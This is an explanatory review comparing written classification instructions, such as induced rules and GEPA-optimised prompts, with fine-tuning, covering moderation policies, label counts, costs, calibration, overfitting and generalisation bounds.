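Reading a written policy doesn't show whether the model follows it. Majumdar and colleagues had models quote the rules behind their decisions on the posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%.

These figures are hard to interpret. Some of the rules concern copyright or phishing, which few of these posts involve, so a model could follow the whole policy and never cite them. The models also chose their quotations after deciding, so a cited rule may not have influenced the decision. Changing the rule is a better test, and Halterman and Keith recommend such controlled changes. For example, a support manager could delete the sentence that makes crash reports urgent and classify the same messages again. If the model still labels the crash reports urgent, it didn't need the sentence and probably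 relied on its prior.

Two models can also read the same policy differently. One post suggested that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labelled it a threat because it promotes violence, while Qwen called it safe because the policy allows provocative political opinions. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement between the models, and their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

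Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. This is evidence that models don't interpret rules in an especially strange way. But a model and a person can also agree because both rely on a word's ordinary meaning and make little use of the codebook. A stronger test would use definitions that depart from ordinary usage, such as a definition of "protest" that excludes supportive rallies.

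Wording that suits a model may also suit people less well. GPT-5 headed its new rule for the disease corpus "Annotate coordinated headless phenotype/pathology complements as DiseaseClass". A doctor would probably prefer "When a sentence lists the features of a disease, label each one." He et al. raise the same concern about their own codebooks, but tested them only on models. Giving the same text to new human annotators would show whether one version can work for both people and models.

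### The governance objection

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, accept that written policies are easy to change, but they object to relying on the prompt alone, for three main reasons:

- A prompt can't guarantee behaviour. The provider's own instructions take priority over the platform's, and users can write posts designed to manipulate the model.
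- Communities may start to write rules that a model can apply instead of the rules they want. Moderators who no longer apply the rules themselves also lose the knowledge they need to revise them.
- A model can't take responsibility for a decision. Users need a way to appeal, so models should only assist people.

The paper contains no experiments, but some of Majumdar and colleagues' results support the first point. Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned on its own list of harms, scored 0.24 on random posts even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, while the general model it was compared with scored 0.44. The second point also applies to the tutoring project, where He and colleagues acknowledge that faster revision could leave experts less time to learn from the data. Labelling contested cases preserves some of that learning because the experts still have to judge real examples and explain their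 judgements.

The first and third objections also apply to other automated systems, and a written policy can make decisions easier to challenge. Bluesky's current software labels an image "porn" when Hive's score for sexual activity reaches 0.90, so a user whose picture scores 0.91 has no reasoning to dispute. With a written rule, a user accused of rudeness can point to the exception for crude language that isn't aimed at anyone.

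That only helps if the platform publishes the exact text the model receives and lets a person overturn the result. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may want to keep prompts secret so that users can't get around them. A platform that publishes its rules can also learn from appeals, because each successful one provides a contested case, a corrected label and a reason, the same combination that improved the tutoring codebook most.

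## Instructions compared with fine-tuning

A team with a few hundred labelled messages can fine-tune a model on them instead of turning them into a written instruction, but it then gives up a text that people can read, edit and dispute. It is hard to say how much accuracy the team would gain, because most studies of induced instructions, including Xiao and colleagues' test on 90 datasets, don't include fine-tuning.

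### What a fair comparison holds fixed

For a fair comparison, instruction induction and fine-tuning should start from the same base model. If an instruction for GPT-5 beats a small fine-tuned model from 2019, the reason may be that GPT-5 is better. Both methods should also get the same labelled examples, including any used only to choose between candidates, as ERGO's validation examples are. Researchers should put similar effort into tuning each method and count the cost of running the classifier as well as the cost of building it.

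A win for instructions over fine-tuning proves little if the fine-tuning settings were not tuned, because a single setting can change the result of a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with training all of a model's weights on a prompt-safety task. The first test was inconclusive. The researchers then used validation data to choose each method's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. LoRA gained 1.88 points and full fine-tuning lost 0.56, making the two equivalent at 84.45% and 84.07%.

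In an early comparison, *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?*, Møller and Aiello (2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning on 23 social science tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, complaints and hate speech. Llama 3 8B averaged 54.7% with a short prompt, 57.1% when the prompt also described each label, and 69.7% after fine-tuning. For the older Llama 2 7B, the figures were 26.8%, 43.2% and 57.9%. But GPT-4 had written the descriptions from the label names alone, so only fine-tuning used the labelled data. The researchers also used the same training recipe for every task, and it didn't suit them all. At detecting humour, Llama 3 scored 86.4% with the descriptions but 44.2% after fine-tuning, which is worse than random guessing.

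### Few labels and many

When labels are few, an instruction has an advantage because the model has already learned most of what the task requires. The labels are needed only to identify which of several familiar definitions applies, and picking one instruction out of 50 takes less than six bits of information. Fine-tuning sets millions of parameters, and many different settings fit the same 20 examples. In *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (2025), where a model sorts images of galaxies into two types, LoRA training adjusts about 15 million parameters and overfits when there are very few labels.

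With many labelled examples, fine-tuning should outperform a written instruction. An instruction is limited to distinctions that the model writing it can put into words and the model following it can apply. Fine-tuning can also capture a boundary that nobody can describe, or combine hundreds of weak clues.

A rough model of both effects gives each method an error rate of b + v/n, where n is the number of labels, b is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and v measures how much the method suffers from having few. The two methods are equally accurate when

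n = (v_weights − v_instruction) / (b_instruction − b_weights)

As an invented example, suppose the instruction has b = 0.15 and v = 1, while fine-tuning has b = 0.10 and v = 11. With 50 labels, the error rate is 17% for the instruction and 32% for fine-tuning. The two rates are equal at 200 labels, and with 1,000 labels fine-tuning is ahead, at 11% against 15%. The formula shows why the crossing point varies so much between tasks. If an instruction can express nearly everything about a task, the denominator is close to zero and fine-tuning needs a huge number of labels to catch up.

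In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) fine-tuned two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on growing numbers of labels from eight datasets. They repeated each run 100 times with different random choices. The table shows the average number of labels the better of the two needed to outperform the best general model. The general models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B.

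| Dataset and number of classes | Labels needed to beat a prompt with no examples | Labels needed to beat demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, film reviews (2) | 350 | 9,000 |
| MRPC, paraphrases (2) | 350 | 375 |
| CoLA, grammatical sentences (2) | 350 | 500 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions (2) | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| AG News (4) | 40 | 300 |
| TREC, question types (6) | 30 | 250 |
| SNIPS, requests to an assistant (7) | 30 | 50 |
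| DBPedia, topics (14) | 40 | 50 |

The paper's title gives 100 labels as the break-even point, but this is an average of values ranging from 30 to 9,000. Fine-tuning needed fewer labels to come out ahead on tasks with more classes. It also needs more labels to lead reliably than to lead on average. On TREC, fine-tuning needs 250 labels to beat demonstrations on average, but 600 for its mean score minus one standard deviation to exceed the mean plus one standard deviation for demonstrations.

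None of the prompts in this study were induced instructions. This matters particularly for TREC, where ERGO's rule about companies helped a lot, so fine-tuning would probably need far more than 30 labels to beat a good induced instruction. No one seems to have published the same curves with induced instructions.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The best-known claim that prompts can beat weight training comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. The name stands for "Genetic-Pareto". GEPA begins with a simple prompt and divides the training data into one set for feedback and another for selection. It then repeats these steps:

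1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set, recording the model's reasoning, any use of tools, and the output.
2. A scoring function grades each output and, where it can, explains the grade in words, for example with the error message from a program that failed to run.
3. A model reads the prompt, the records and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
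4. If the new prompt beats the old one on the same batch, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. In systems that chain several prompts together, GEPA rewrites one prompt at a time.

The "Pareto" part is how GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite. Suppose the selection set has three examples. Prompt A gets the first two right, B gets only the third, and C gets only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every example. It keeps B, despite its lower average, because only B gets the third example right. It then chooses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always rewrote the prompt with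 the best average.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with using GRPO to train the executing model, Qwen3 8B, on each task. GRPO is the form of reinforcement learning that Xiao and colleagues used to train their inducing models.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
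| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, consulting another model without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA outscored GRPO by six points on average and used up to 35 times fewer *rollouts* (complete attempts at a task, each followed by a score). The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO ran for 24,000. But there was no way to tell at that point that no better prompt would follow, and GEPA went on to use 3,593 rollouts. Measured by total rollouts, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer than GRPO. GRPO also looks like a weak baseline on some tasks, since 24,000 rollouts raised the score by only one point on HotpotQA and lowered it by one on IFBench. Agrawal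 and colleagues used LoRA for the GRPO runs and report a similar result when GRPO trained all of the weights.

This is weak evidence about classification with labelled data, where the natural alternative is supervised fine-tuning. GRPO learns only from the scores of the model's own attempts. Suppose a model gives the correct class of a message a probability of 5%. Five attempts will all miss it 77% of the time, and then every reward is zero and GRPO learns nothing from that message. Supervised fine-tuning uses the correct label directly, so it makes that class more likely every time.

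GEPA also has less to reflect on when the output is a single label, as Xiao and colleagues suggested. In the six tasks, by contrast, the feedback can show which requirement the model missed or which document it failed to find. The lack of such feedback may partly explain why GEPA did no better than plain demonstrations in Cui and colleagues' tests.

### Rules from thousands of contracts

Badhe and Shah (2026), in *Prompt-Level Distillation*, compare written rules with fine-tuning on tasks that do have labels. They use a large "teacher" model to write instructions for a smaller "student":

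1. The teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, reads one labelled example at a time, explains why the label is correct, and turns the explanation into a general rule.
2. A program groups rules with similar meanings and discards any that don't belong to a group. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then merges each group into one instruction.
3. The student classifies the training examples with the merged instructions. Gemini 3 Pro revises them after seeing some of the errors and some correct answers, and this repeats until the error rate on validation data stops falling.

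The third step is needed because rules based on single examples often conflict. In Contract-NLI, the task is to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Under one rule, a contract that requires the return of information "upon request" counted as support for the statement that information must be returned when the contract ends, but under another it counted as "not mentioned". Revising the instructions raised macro-F1 on this dataset by about 2.5 points on average, but made almost no difference on an easier task.

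The table compares the finished instructions with a short prompt and with fine-tuning on the same student models. The first two rows for each model give macro-F1 and the third gives accuracy.

| Student and dataset | Short prompt | Fine-tuned | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, StereoSet (type of stereotype) | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Contract-NLI | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
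| Mistral Small 3.1, StereoSet | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, Contract-NLI | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, LogiQA | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The rules scored higher in all six cases, but only Gemma's lead on Contract-NLI is large. The fine-tuning baseline is also unusual. Badhe and Shah trained the student on reasoning the teacher wrote, whereas the obvious choice with 7,191 labelled examples is to train it on the labels. On LogiQA, fine-tuning with more than 7,000 examples did no better than the short prompt, so the training may not have worked properly.

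Contract-NLI suits written rules especially well because it divides more neatly than a support archive. It tests every contract against the same 17 statements, and the grouping step produced 17 groups, so the student had roughly one detailed rule for each statement in the test.

Badhe and Shah tested how instructions improve as they are written from more examples. With Gemini 2 Flash as the student, macro-F1 on Contract-NLI rose from 0.77 with 1,030 examples to 0.80 with 4,119 and 0.83 with 6,178, then stayed at that level. The prompt grew only from 4,062 to 4,630 tokens. In the Prompt-MII experiments, the trained models' instructions got worse after 20 examples. Handling examples one at a time and merging the rules later probably helps, because no model has to process thousands of examples at once. Badhe and Shah don't report matching results for fine-tuning, so their data can't show how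 many examples it would take for the two methods to perform equally well.

### Five hundred labels on thirteen tasks

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It replaced the models in 24 recent language-processing papers, most of which had trained a model for a particular task, with Jev, the commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. With a prompt and no labels, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original method had learned from the paper's own labels.

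The most common reason for falling short was a convention that the label's name doesn't reveal. In one hate speech dataset, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the poster's own group. Jev took the name literally and applied the label to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150.

Šuppa and Kopčan then gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set, on 13 tasks where Jev had done worse than the original method. They measured how much of the gap each one closed:

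share closed = (new score − Jev's score with a prompt) / (original method's score − Jev's score with a prompt)

The table gives the median share. The first column covers eight tasks that the researchers chose for their large gaps, and its last two figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Eight tasks | All 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, question text rewritten by GEPA | 35% | not tested |
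| Jev, several optimised questions with fitted weights | 72% | 72% |
| Small fine-tuned model, usually RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned with LoRA | 94% | 97% |

The method in the first row is the closest to an induced instruction, and it closed the least of the gap. The method in the second row goes beyond written text by asking Jev several questions about each input and feeding the answers into a logistic regression, a simple formula that learns from the labels how much weight to give each answer. In 6 of the 13 tasks, the questions also came with eight similar labelled examples. That version did about as well as the small fine-tuned models, but LoRA was clearly ahead of both.

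The first two rows and the last use different base models, so Šuppa and Kopčan also ran the optimised questions on Qwen3.8-27B. With the base model held fixed, LoRA scored higher on all 13 tasks, by a median of 4.6 points, and the lead was statistically significant on eight. However, the search had optimised the questions for Jev, and questions optimised for Qwen might have narrowed the gap.

Written conventions explain only a little of the improvement from the optimised questions. Šuppa and Kopčan found 65 sentences in those questions that state a convention, and these are in effect decision rules. Adding those sentences to the original question raised the score by 2.5 points, while the full set of optimised questions raised it by 14.4. Most of the gain must have come from the other parts of the method, such as the extra questions, the fitted weights and the labelled examples.

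The researchers also refitted the weights with fewer labels while keeping the questions the same.

| Labels used to fit the weights | Share closed, all questions | Share closed, questions without labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | −2% |
| 100 | 61% | 10% |
| 250 | 66% | 42% |
| 400 | 75% | 57% |

This may not contradict the idea that text does best with few labels, because the formula that combines the answers is also a trained model, and 50 labels are too few to train it well. On the seven tasks in the last column, the result was slightly worse than with a plain prompt. The true figures for small numbers of labels may also be lower than those in the table, because the search had already used all 500 labels to find the questions.

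Nobody has yet compared induced instructions, used without demonstrations, with supervised fine-tuning on the same model and the same labelled examples, across label counts from 10 to 10,000. The existing evidence favours LoRA when a team has about 500 labels and can train a strong open model, but it doesn't show how few labels would be enough for LoRA to be the better choice.

### Training with an instruction in the prompt

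A team can also combine written instructions with fine-tuning. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) optimised the prompt, fine-tuned the weights with that prompt in place, and then optimised the prompt again. They found that the two methods worked better together than either did alone.

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) examines what happens when the instruction used in fine-tuning is later reworded. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using 10,000 labelled pairs and one fixed instruction in each run. Choi then tested the models with ten other wordings of the instruction and calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

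| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Training made the two smaller models much less sensitive to wording. The 8-billion-weight model was less sensitive after training with the short instruction than with the detailed one. Training with the short instruction also gave slightly higher average scores at all three sizes. Induced instructions tend to be detailed, with definitions and exclusions, so a shorter one may be worth trying for training. However, the pattern at 8 billion weights was weaker in a Gemma model and absent in a Mistral one. Choi also didn't test the models with the instruction they had trained on, which is the one a team would normally use.

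The wording of the training instruction can also affect a model's other abilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, fine-tuned models with 20 paraphrases of the same task description. Scores on that task hardly changed, but scores on earlier and unfamiliar tasks varied widely. The paraphrases that best preserved performance on earlier tasks also tended to give better results on new ones. With these paraphrases, the model could usually predict the correct outputs fairly well even before training, so a team can pick one without training 20 models. The choice matters little for a model that only sorts support messages, but more for one that also answers them.

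A team should store the exact text of whichever instruction it trains with alongside the weights. The galaxy classifier performed worse when its prompt differed from the one used in training.

### Running and updating the classifier

Neither method takes much time or money to build. In Šuppa and Kopčan's work, a search for better questions took a median of 11 minutes and $1.66, while LoRA took about an hour on one H100 GPU. By comparison, labelling 500 messages at one a minute would take more than eight hours.

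Running costs depend more on how a team hosts the model. A set of rules like the one for Contract-NLI adds 4,630 tokens to every request, or 463 million over 100,000 classifications. On GPT-6 Luna that would cost about $46, or $5 with caching. A fine-tuned model doesn't need the rules. But since OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, the team would probably have to run an open model on its own or rented hardware, and pay for that hardware even when it's idle.

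Good measurements of speed are scarce. Šuppa and Kopčan didn't time their classifiers. Badhe and Shah report that Gemma, the student, is 80 times faster than its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, but this doesn't show whether a student with a long list of rules is faster than a fine-tuned one. An optimised prompt can save time by shortening the answer. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a mathematics test included an instruction to give only the final answer, which cut the average response time from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds. A classifier that already outputs a single label can't save time this way unless it reasons first.

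The clearest advantage of an instruction is that it is easy to update. If the support team decides that refund requests are no longer urgent, the manager only has to change a sentence. To retrain a fine-tuned model, someone would first have to find and relabel all the refund requests marked "urgent" in the archive. The optimised questions fall in between, because their text is easy to edit but the fitted weights also depend on the old labels.

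Prompts written by GEPA and other methods transfer unevenly between models. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with hand-written prompts than with GEPA's on both an algebra test and a science test. Jev's optimised questions improved all five other models that Šuppa and Kopčan tried, but each model needed labelled data to refit the weights.

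A team may also want to know how sure the classifier is, for example to send doubtful messages to a person. A classifier is *calibrated* if about 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Jev wasn't well calibrated at first, with an average gap of 0.206 between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Šuppa and Kopčan reduced the gap to 0.048 with a method called temperature scaling, which uses labelled examples to choose one number, T, and recalculates each class's probability as

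p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which class ranks first. The method works for both prompted and fine-tuned models, as long as the software gives the probability of every class. Here, 400 labels were enough. The method can't restore information that the provider has removed. Jev rounds probabilities to two decimal places, and for 1.8% of a set of requests to an assistant, it gave the correct class a probability of exactly zero. A fine-tuned model on the team's own hardware doesn't have that limit, but Šuppa and Kopčan don't report whether its probabilities were better calibrated.

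## Overfitting and performance on different data

An instruction that gets 95% of a team's labelled messages right may get only 80% right in use. The team may have picked it because it happened to score well on the messages used to compare instructions. It may contain a rule that holds in the training examples only by chance, such as that urgent messages mention a Tuesday. Or the new messages may come from a different source, such as customers of a new product.

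When an instruction scores well by chance, its score is too high, but it isn't worse than the other candidates. An instruction is worse if it includes a rule based on a coincidence in the examples, such as a rule about Tuesdays. Testing on fresh labelled messages from the same archive will expose both problems, but only labelled messages from the new product can show how well the instruction classifies that product's messages.

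### Picking the luckiest candidate

The highest score among several candidate instructions usually overstates that instruction's true accuracy, but scoring each candidate on more examples reduces the error. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the instruction's true accuracy and n is the number of examples. At 80% accuracy, it falls from about 9 percentage points on 20 examples to 4 on 100.

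Suppose 50 candidates are each 80% accurate and make independent errors. On average, the best of them will score about 97% on 20 examples and 88% on 100. Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult messages, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a standard correction that pulls each score towards the average of all the candidates:

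estimate = μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here y is the candidate's score, μ the average over candidates, s the standard error of the score, and τ the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies. If μ is 80% and τ is 3 points, a candidate that scores 95% has an estimated accuracy of 81.5% if it was tested on 20 examples and 85.4% if it was tested on 100.

Zhu and colleagues applied the correction to results from Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose prompt they improved over eight rounds of tests on real users. Each round compared up to three new prompts with the current one. Among the prompts that passed safety checks, the researchers kept the one that most increased the share of users who came back the next day. The measured gains compound to a relative improvement of 29.4%, which the correction reduces to 13.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 22.7%). More than half of the apparent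 gain therefore came from choosing prompts by their measured scores. The same inflation affects classification accuracy whenever a team picks the prompt with the highest score and reports that score.

### Seventy-two runs with 20 questions each

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often prompt optimisation helps when labelled data are scarce. They ran six methods, including APE, Promptbreeder and a DSPy-style search, on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each method tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers scored the best prompt on 100 other questions. They repeated this three times on each of four tasks, and the optimised prompt scored below the plain zero-shot prompt in 49% of the 72 runs.

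The table gives test scores averaged over the three repeats. The third column is calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Zero-shot | Average of six methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench, judging answers | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| HelpSteer2, judging answers with a rubric | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| WildBench, answering users' requests | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum, summarising news articles | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

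All six methods improved the average on HelpSteer2, so most of the failures must come from the other three tasks. If every HelpSteer2 run succeeded, about 65% of the runs on the other tasks failed. But the losses were mostly tiny, at 0.4 points on average over those three tasks. "Coin flip" makes optimisation sound riskier than it was here, because a change with no real effect will also score lower about half the time.

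Zhang and colleagues blame noisy selection and overfitting. The methods that revise prompts repeatedly scored up to 5.6 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions. APE, which doesn't revise its prompts, had no such gap. It gained only 1.3 points on HelpSteer2, while four of the other methods gained between 5.8 and 6.8.

The gains on HelpSteer2 came from getting Haiku to write a structured assessment in a fixed data format, which the task calls for and Haiku can produce but doesn't by default. Every method that scored at least 73.8 improved greatly on Haiku's unstructured prose. A classifier whose prompt already lists the permitted labels has little to gain from a better format. However, it may have a similar gap in its definitions, as Sonnet did with hate speech in Ethos, where ERGO's gain was far larger than any in this study. The four tasks consist of judging and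 writing, so they can't show how often optimisation fails when the labels follow a private convention.

The results also depended on the model. On Amazon Nova Lite, a cheaper model, only one method improved on zero-shot for HelpSteer2, while four did so for Feedback-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues propose a *headroom test* for deciding whether to optimise a prompt. A team writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts and compares the best one with the zero-shot prompt on 20 held-out questions. If the best candidate scores more than two points higher, optimisation is worth trying. Otherwise, the team keeps the zero-shot prompt. The test takes about ten minutes and costs $5, and it separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks.

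The test has the selection problem it is meant to avoid. For a classifier, each of the 20 questions is worth five percentage points of accuracy, so one more correct answer is enough to pass. If the current prompt and ten candidates are all 80% accurate, with independent errors, at least one candidate will pass about 85% of the time. A safer version would pick the best candidate on one set of examples and compare it with the current prompt on another, larger set.

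Optimisation may sometimes make a prompt much worse. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) gave GPT-4o mini difficult arithmetic problems, with 30 for training and 50 for testing. The starting prompt scored 62.4%, a standard request to reason step by step scored 68.0%, and a fixed prompt written for arithmetic scored 70.0%. Prompts from GEPA scored 34.0% and those from Singh's own extension of GEPA scored 46.4%, both well below the starting prompt.

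Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, but the figures are hard to reconcile. In the one run with published training scores, GEPA's starting prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems. Overfitting can't explain that difference, because nobody had optimised the prompt yet. The two sets may differ in difficulty, or the scoring may have been inconsistent. Singh also reimplemented GEPA instead of using the original software. The result is a good reason to include a simple fixed prompt in any comparison, but weak evidence that GEPA usually halves a model's accuracy.

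### Why a short text should generalise

Even a large search over instructions can cause only limited overfitting, because there aren't many short, sensible texts. A mathematical bound makes this precise. If a single instruction is fixed before anyone looks at the examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on n random examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

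To cover every possible instruction at once, give each instruction I a prior probability P(I), again fixed in advance. Then divide a total failure probability δ among the instructions in proportion to P(I). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δP(I) and solving for ε gives

ε = √[ (ln(1/P(I)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every instruction's true error is at most its training error plus that instruction's ε. The term ln(1/P(I)) is the instruction's *description length* in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which is larger for longer or less predictable texts.

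The next table sets δ to 0.05.

| Instruction | Description length (nats) | ε, 200 examples | ε, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, each of 50,000 tokens equally likely | 1,082 | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| 100 tokens, at 1.5 nats per token | 150 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 300 tokens, at 1.5 nats per token | 450 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| One of 50 candidates written beforehand | 3.9 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| A single instruction fixed beforehand | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

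An ε above 1 is uninformative, since no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. Treating all tokens as equally likely therefore gives no guarantee with 200 examples, because it puts most of the prior probability on gibberish. A language model prior gives sensible English a much higher probability. At 1.5 nats per token, the bound for a 100-token instruction falls below 1, though it is still loose. For a more typical instruction of 300 tokens, even this prior gives no guarantee.

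The last two rows apply when the inducing model hasn't seen the examples used for scoring. The length of the text then doesn't matter, so 50 candidates count as 50 possibilities. For a team with a few hundred labels, setting some aside gives a much better guarantee than any calculation based on the training examples.

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied a close variant of this bound, with a language model as the prior, to image classifiers controlled by short text prompts. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within 6 percentage points of the actual error. Earlier bounds based on the weights of a neural network, with a prior that doesn't depend on the data, put the limit at 93% or higher.

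An instruction can perform poorly even when the gap between its training and test error is small. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) separates error due to limited data from error that remains because the prompt can't express the task or the model misinterprets it.

### A bound for hate speech

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to get a useful guarantee from 150 to 300 examples. They classified comments from Ethos with Gemini 2.0 Flash and searched for prompts with the ProTeGi algorithm, aiming for the lowest bound in some runs and the highest accuracy in one. They used a language model as the prior and began its input with a sentence about labelling hate speech to make sensible prompts more probable.

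The table compares three prompts under that prior. The bounds hold with 90% confidence and assume 160 scored examples for each prompt.

| Prompt | Description length (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Optimised for accuracy: a long question listing protected groups and harmful intent | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
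| Optimised for the bound: "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The long question had the lowest training error, but its error rose by 5.4 points on new comments. The four-word question did slightly better on the test set than in training. This pattern is consistent with overfitting to a small dataset, although the differences in test error are within the margin of uncertainty. The guarantee of at most 46.8% error is barely better than chance and far above the actual error of 11.2%.

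The prompt "Is this hate speech?" contains almost no information from the labels. It works because Gemini's default classification of hate speech is already close to the dataset's. An arbitrary rule, like the one about customers on the Basic plan, would have a longer description and so a looser bound. A team that minimises the bound on a small dataset will therefore tend to get an instruction the model could have written without any examples.

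Madras and colleagues optimised the prior itself by having ProTeGi write a longer text for the language model to read first, chosen to make earlier successful prompts more probable. The resulting prompt had a test error of 10.4%, the lowest of all, but its bound was 58.7%, looser than with the one-sentence prior.

### How prompts collect narrow rules

All of these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. When they don't, a prompt full of special cases can do worse than the short prompt it replaced.

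In *DLPO*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied TextGrad, a toolkit that rewrites prompts from written feedback much as ProTeGi does. On school mathematics problems, the optimised prompts scored about 10 points higher in training than in validation. Peng and colleagues then added a step that simplified sentences and deleted irrelevant ones. With prompts learned from one mathematics dataset, this step raised accuracy from 81.0% to 87.2% on an object-counting test, and by 0.9 and 2.6 points on two other mathematics datasets.

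Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. In a counting task, a broad rule might be to list every item before giving the total. A narrow one might be to count tomatoes as vegetables. The narrow rule fixes one training example and is irrelevant to nearly everything else. Fu and colleagues define a prompt's inefficiency as

length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

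where a rule's scope, from 0 to 1, reflects how relevant it is across the inputs the prompt should handle. A 150-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 30. If narrow rules double its length and halve its average scope, the figure rises to 180.

Nobody can measure scope exactly, so TextReg uses a model's judgement. It changes the usual cycle of errors and revisions in three places:

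1. **Before a revision**, a model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for single cases, and changes of style. Only the general rules go forward. A store called the RuleBank counts how often each rule has come up, and a recurring rule is more likely to pass.
2. **After a revision**, the system compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, or a model judges that its rules have become narrower, the system writes advice on what to shorten or generalise.
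3. **At the next revision**, the model receives both the corrections and this advice. If they conflict, correcting the errors takes priority.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on harder versions with five and seven. In one family of puzzles, the model works out the objects' order from clues, and in the other it tracks objects through a series of swaps. GPT-4o revised the prompts, and four small open models used them. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over the four models. The first column is calculated from the published scores.

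| Puzzle | Fixed step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad with more calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

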